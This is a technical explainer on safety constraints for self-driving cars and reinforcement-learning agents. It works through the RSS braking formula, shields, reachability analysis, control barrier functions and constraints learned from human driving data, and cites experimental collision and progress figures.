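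In the braking example, a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary obstacle 60 metres ahead. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 8 m/s² then takes another 27.6 metres, so $d_{\min}$ is 37.8 metres. The car comes within that distance of the obstacle at 1.1 seconds, about 0.6 seconds before its last chance to stop. If the designer assumes braking of only 4 m/s², $d_{\min}$ is 65.4 metres, and the car is already in breach when the example begins.

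The car's motion is the same in both cases, so the verdict at 60 metres depends only on the assumed braking. Assuming the lower figure on a dry road makes the car react 28 metres earlier than it has to. Assuming the higher figure on the wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², leads to a crash, because the car doesn't react until 37.8 metres and needs 50 metres to stop even with an instant response.

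The formula also flags the tailgater that time to collision (TTC) misses, the car 5 metres behind a lorry at 30 m/s. If each vehicle can brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap is 19 metres. It grows to 30 metres if the lorry might brake at 10 m/s², and to 75 metres if it might stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that assuming an instant stop would keep traffic from flowing normally, and argue that regulators should set the assumed braking rates. They acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. In the worst case, a car that kept the 19-metre gap would hit a lorry braking at 10 m/s² at a relative speed of about 10 m/s.

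### Shields

A shield needs a rule for rejecting actions and a replacement for each action it rejects. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the basic construction in small grid worlds. From a model of the world and a safety property, such as never entering lava, the software computes the risk of every action in every state and blocks those whose risk exceeds a threshold. With thresholds of 1 percent and 0.1 percent, the agents still had a few violations, which is expected because both thresholds allow some risk.

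A car has too many states for such a list, so driving shields usually check only what the car is about to do. For example, *SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), which was also tested on public roads, adds a layer of hand-written checks to a planner trained to imitate 300 hours of human driving. The layer rejects a planned path if the car could not physically follow it, if it breaks certain traffic rules, or if it comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. The car then takes the most similar path that passes the checks, from a set that includes an emergency stop.

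In simulation, the checks cut collisions from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, where a collision includes passing within 5 centimetres of a road boundary. The checks also increased how often the car fell well behind the recorded human driver, from 214 to 277 times per 1,000 miles. During more than 150 miles of driving in San Francisco with safety drivers, the fallback layer controlled the car 7.9 percent of the time.

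A shield can also learn its model. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's experience and by default rebuilds the shield every 1,000 episodes. This removes the need for a model in advance but brings back part of the original problem, because early in training the shield must either block actions it has little data on or let some unsafe ones through.

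### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis computes the irrecoverable states. It treats driving as a game in which the car tries to keep its distance and the other driver tries to cause a collision. The value $V$ of a state is the smallest distance that will occur if both play optimally. The irrecoverable states are those where $V$ is zero or less, because the car can't be sure of avoiding a collision from them.

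With a stationary obstacle there is no opponent, and $V$ is the remaining distance minus the stopping distance. In the example, $V$ is +1 metre at 1.7 seconds and −1 metre at 1.8 seconds. The car therefore gets its warning at the last decision that can still prevent the crash.

The designer has to know how the car responds to its controls and which manoeuvres other drivers can make. The computation also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *DualShield* by computing $V$ beforehand for the car and one other vehicle, then looking it up for each vehicle nearby. They tested the method in simulated U-turns across traffic. But escaping one vehicle may put the car in the path of another, and when no action satisfies every constraint, their filter relaxes the constraints.

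Approximating $V$ with a neural network also reduces the computation. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) used a learned value function to filter the commands of a small-scale F1Tenth racing car. The car crashed in all 30 runs without the filter, after an average of 36 metres, but in none of the 30 runs with it, when it averaged 187 metres in 25 seconds. The filter didn't reduce progress here because the original controller couldn't stay on the track. Every run began in a state that the method had already verified as safe.

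If the network learns from driving data, its boundary may be wrong where there is little data. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* learns its safe set from recordings of extreme driving, and lists unseen manoeuvres and imperfect estimates of the car's state among the remaining problems.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that intervenes only at the boundary has to brake as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* acts earlier and more gently. It is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more wherever the car is safe, and the filter limits how fast it may fall:

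$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ \ge\ -\gamma h .$$

The closer the car is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach. At each step, the filter finds which of the actions that meet this condition is closest to the agent's own.

For the braking car, $h$ can be the distance to the obstacle minus $v^2/2a$. At a constant 20 m/s, $h$ falls by 20 metres per second. With $\gamma=1$ per second, the condition allows this only while $h$ is at least 20 metres, so the car has to start slowing down at 45 metres. If it were still travelling at 20 m/s at 35 metres, it would have to brake at 4 m/s², and at 25 metres it would need the full 8 m/s². A larger $\gamma$ makes the braking later and harsher, and with $\gamma=3$ it begins at 32 metres.

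The barrier function has to account for stopping distance. Suppose a designer uses only the distance to the obstacle and lets it shrink by at most a tenth per decision. At 20 m/s the car covers 2 metres per decision, so the filter first intervenes at 20 metres, too late to avoid a crash. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) shows that filters checking only one step ahead often reach a point where no available action meets the condition. The paper's filter predicts what would happen if every car braked to a standstill along its route, and uses the smallest clearance in that prediction as the barrier.

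The experiments compared filters on simulated copies of a roundabout and an intersection in Aachen, with 12 to 16 cars driven by deliberately undertrained policies. A fallback means a car had to abandon its planned action and brake.

| Filter | Collisions per km | Cars reaching their exit per second | Fallbacks per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 0.87 | – |
| Safest one-step barrier function | 0.25 | 1.12 | – |
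| Shield that switches to braking | 0 | 1.18 | 65.7 |
| Filter by Xu and colleagues | 0 | 1.20 | 3.3 |

Safety didn't reduce progress in this test, because cars that crash don't reach their exits. The shield was as safe as the new barrier function and let through almost as many cars, but it overrode the cars about 20 times as often.

After further training, the filtered cars replaced 1,264 recorded human drivers on the roundabout. They had no collisions over 115 kilometres, and their median travel time was 14 percent shorter, though the ride was much jerkier. That distance shows only that the collision rate is probably below one per 38 kilometres, so assurance of safety has to come from the proof. The proof assumes that every car runs the filter and broadcasts its position, speed and route without delay. The test included no pedestrians or cyclists.

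### What an agent learns behind a filter

An agent can't learn what a crash is if a filter prevents every crash. Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, measured this effect on highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways, by training some agents with a barrier-function filter and some without. One filtered agent also received a penalty that grew with the size of each correction the filter made.

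| Training | Filter during the test | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | Off | 3.07% | 83% |
| Filter | On | 0% | 93% |
| Filter | Off | 29.27% | 48% |
| Filter and correction penalty | On | 0% | 88% |
| Filter and correction penalty | Off | 4.33% | 90% |

When its filter was removed, the agent trained with one crashed almost ten times as often as the agent trained without one. The penalty removed most of this dependence on the filter. The loss of progress varied with the traffic. In a simulator where other vehicles react, the plain filter lowered the share of drives that reached the goal from 88 to 69 percent. With the penalty, the share was 82 percent.

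Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021), in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, used much simpler rules in the same way. Their agent follows another car on a simulated motorway. One rule, or "cage", sets a minimum braking force based on TTC, and the other sets one based on *headway*, the time the agent's car would take to cover the gap at its present speed. The car brakes with the largest force that either rule requires or the agent chooses. The agent loses 0.1 points at every step on which it breaches a rule, so the breach acts as a label that doesn't depend on a crash.

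The agent trained with the cages had no collisions during training, compared with 30 for the agent trained without them. The researchers then tested both agents without the cages, each for up to ten hours of simulated driving, and neither crashed. The agent trained with the cages kept a minimum headway of 1.69 seconds, compared with 1.53 for the other, although its smallest gap in metres was slightly shorter. The cages made a much larger difference for a deliberately weak network, which crashed in all 120 test drives when trained without them and in none when trained with them.

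These results don't mean that the thresholds suit every road. In the braking example, the TTC rule starts braking gently at 50 metres, which is early enough on a dry road. On the wet road, the car would hit the obstacle because it would need full braking from that distance. Kuutti and colleagues designed the rules for following a moving car, where the speed difference is usually small.

Xu and colleagues also trained their unsafe policies further with the filter running and a penalty for each correction. No collisions occurred during this extra training. Afterwards, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre without the filter, down from 0.89.

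### Inferring rules from what drivers avoid

If nobody can write a rule down, a learner may be able to infer it from people who already follow it. The usual reasoning is that when good drivers avoid something that would benefit them, it is probably forbidden. For example, driving along the hard shoulder past a queue would save time, so the fact that careful drivers never do it suggests a rule against it.

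Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, turn this idea into readable rules:

1. They describe each recorded moment by a few measurements, such as speed and the distance to surrounding cars.
2. A *one-class decision tree*, which needs only examples of acceptable behaviour, divides the measurements into ranges where the recorded moments cluster. Together, these ranges form a set of boxes.
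3. Anything outside the boxes counts as a violation with a cost of 1, and an agent trains under a limit on that cost.
4. After training, they discard the rules that the agent hardly ever broke. An agent looking for reward had little reason to go there, so the drivers' absence is weak evidence of a prohibition.

On highD, agents with the learned rules collided and left the road less often than ordinary agents and agents with hand-designed penalties for both events. They also earned more reward. The method works without crashes or a reviewer, but it needs recordings of good drivers and measurements that capture what those drivers respond to.

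The method can mistake unusual driving for unsafe driving. One of its rules forbids driving slower than 20.67 m/s (74 km/h), presumably because the recorded traffic rarely did. The car in the braking example would violate this rule at 20 m/s, and braking for the obstacle would keep it in violation. The last step kept the rule because the agent violated it in more than one check in a thousand, a low threshold that clumsy driving early in training could easily exceed.

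Another rule requires a gap of at least 18.83 metres to the cars in front and behind. It ignores how fast the gap is closing, because the measurements don't include other vehicles' speeds. For a car at 40 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 86 metres, assuming a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 8 m/s² for both vehicles. In slow traffic, 18.83 metres is far more than necessary. A third rule pushes the agent out of the right lane when the lane to its left is empty for a long way. Baert and colleagues themselves call this rule debatable.

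A deeper tree fits the recorded driving more closely and makes this confusion worse. Baert and colleagues warn that it can exclude acceptable situations that don't occur in the recordings. A shallow tree leaves out real constraints, and without examples of unsafe driving, we can't tell from the recordings alone how deep the tree should be.

### When the rule is right and the car still crashes

A correct rule can't help a car that misperceives its surroundings. The Cruise car, for example, pulled over instead of stopping because its software misread the impact. To answer this kind of objection, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose redundant sensing, in which at least two independent systems detect every object. They estimate that testing each system separately would take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

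The reply depends on the two systems failing independently. Suppose each misses a vital object once in 32,000 hours. If the misses are unrelated, both systems fail together about once in a billion hours. If one miss in ten coincides with a miss by the other system, they fail together once in 320,000 hours, about 3,000 times as often. Fog or an obstruction can affect several sensors at once, so the estimate of joint failures needs evidence from real failures.

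Other road users can also break the assumptions. When another driver cuts in illegally, there may be no action that meets every constraint. Wang's filter then relaxes the limit on the distance to the car behind and tries to restore safety as quickly as possible. This is sensible, but the original guarantee no longer applies. A car that assumed the worst of everyone would avoid such surprises but could barely move in traffic. RSS provides a weaker guarantee, that the car won't be at fault, which may be enough in court but doesn't rule out injuring a pedestrian.

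The hardest objection to answer is that rules omit harms nobody foresaw. The filter by Xu and colleagues has no right-of-way rule. Cars using it entered the roundabout ahead of circulating cars that were only about 1.4 seconds away, whereas people waited for gaps of about 3.9 seconds. In one case, a circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. Every car met the safety condition, but part of the travel time they saved came from ignoring right of way, which the condition left out.

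RSS includes a broad duty to avoid any accident that the car can avoid without causing another, which covers accidents that nobody listed beforehand. But the duty still depends on what the designers count as an accident. A rule about avoiding collisions doesn't cover what the car does after a collision, which is when the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian.

### What crashes can still correct

A stated rule makes an outcome label more informative, because engineers can check whether the car broke the rule before it crashed. If it did, they should look for a fault in the software that enforces the rule. If it didn't, either an assumption was false or a rule is missing. For example, with an assumed braking of 8 m/s², a gap of 45 metres to the obstacle would count as safe. If the car responds correctly at that distance and still crashes on a wet road, the assumed braking was too high.

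Some parameters can be set without a crash. Vitelli and colleagues took their limits on acceleration and steering from vehicle tests, and a braking test on a wet track would safely give the 4 m/s² figure. Choosing how much bad behaviour to expect from others is harder. A designer can measure how hard people usually brake, but the rare driver who brakes harder matters most, and stricter limits make the car slower for everyone. Collisions and near misses show when the limits are too loose, and records of needless braking show when they are too tight.

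Engineers often discover missing rules only through failures. In one simulated drive, SafetyNet's planner had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback path passed too near that vehicle. Vitelli and colleagues traced this to their checks, which set no minimum distance from the lane boundary. They could find the gap from one failure because they examined it and could read the rules. Engineers can do the same with each of Waymo's seven pedestrian injury crashes by comparing it with the rules the car was following.
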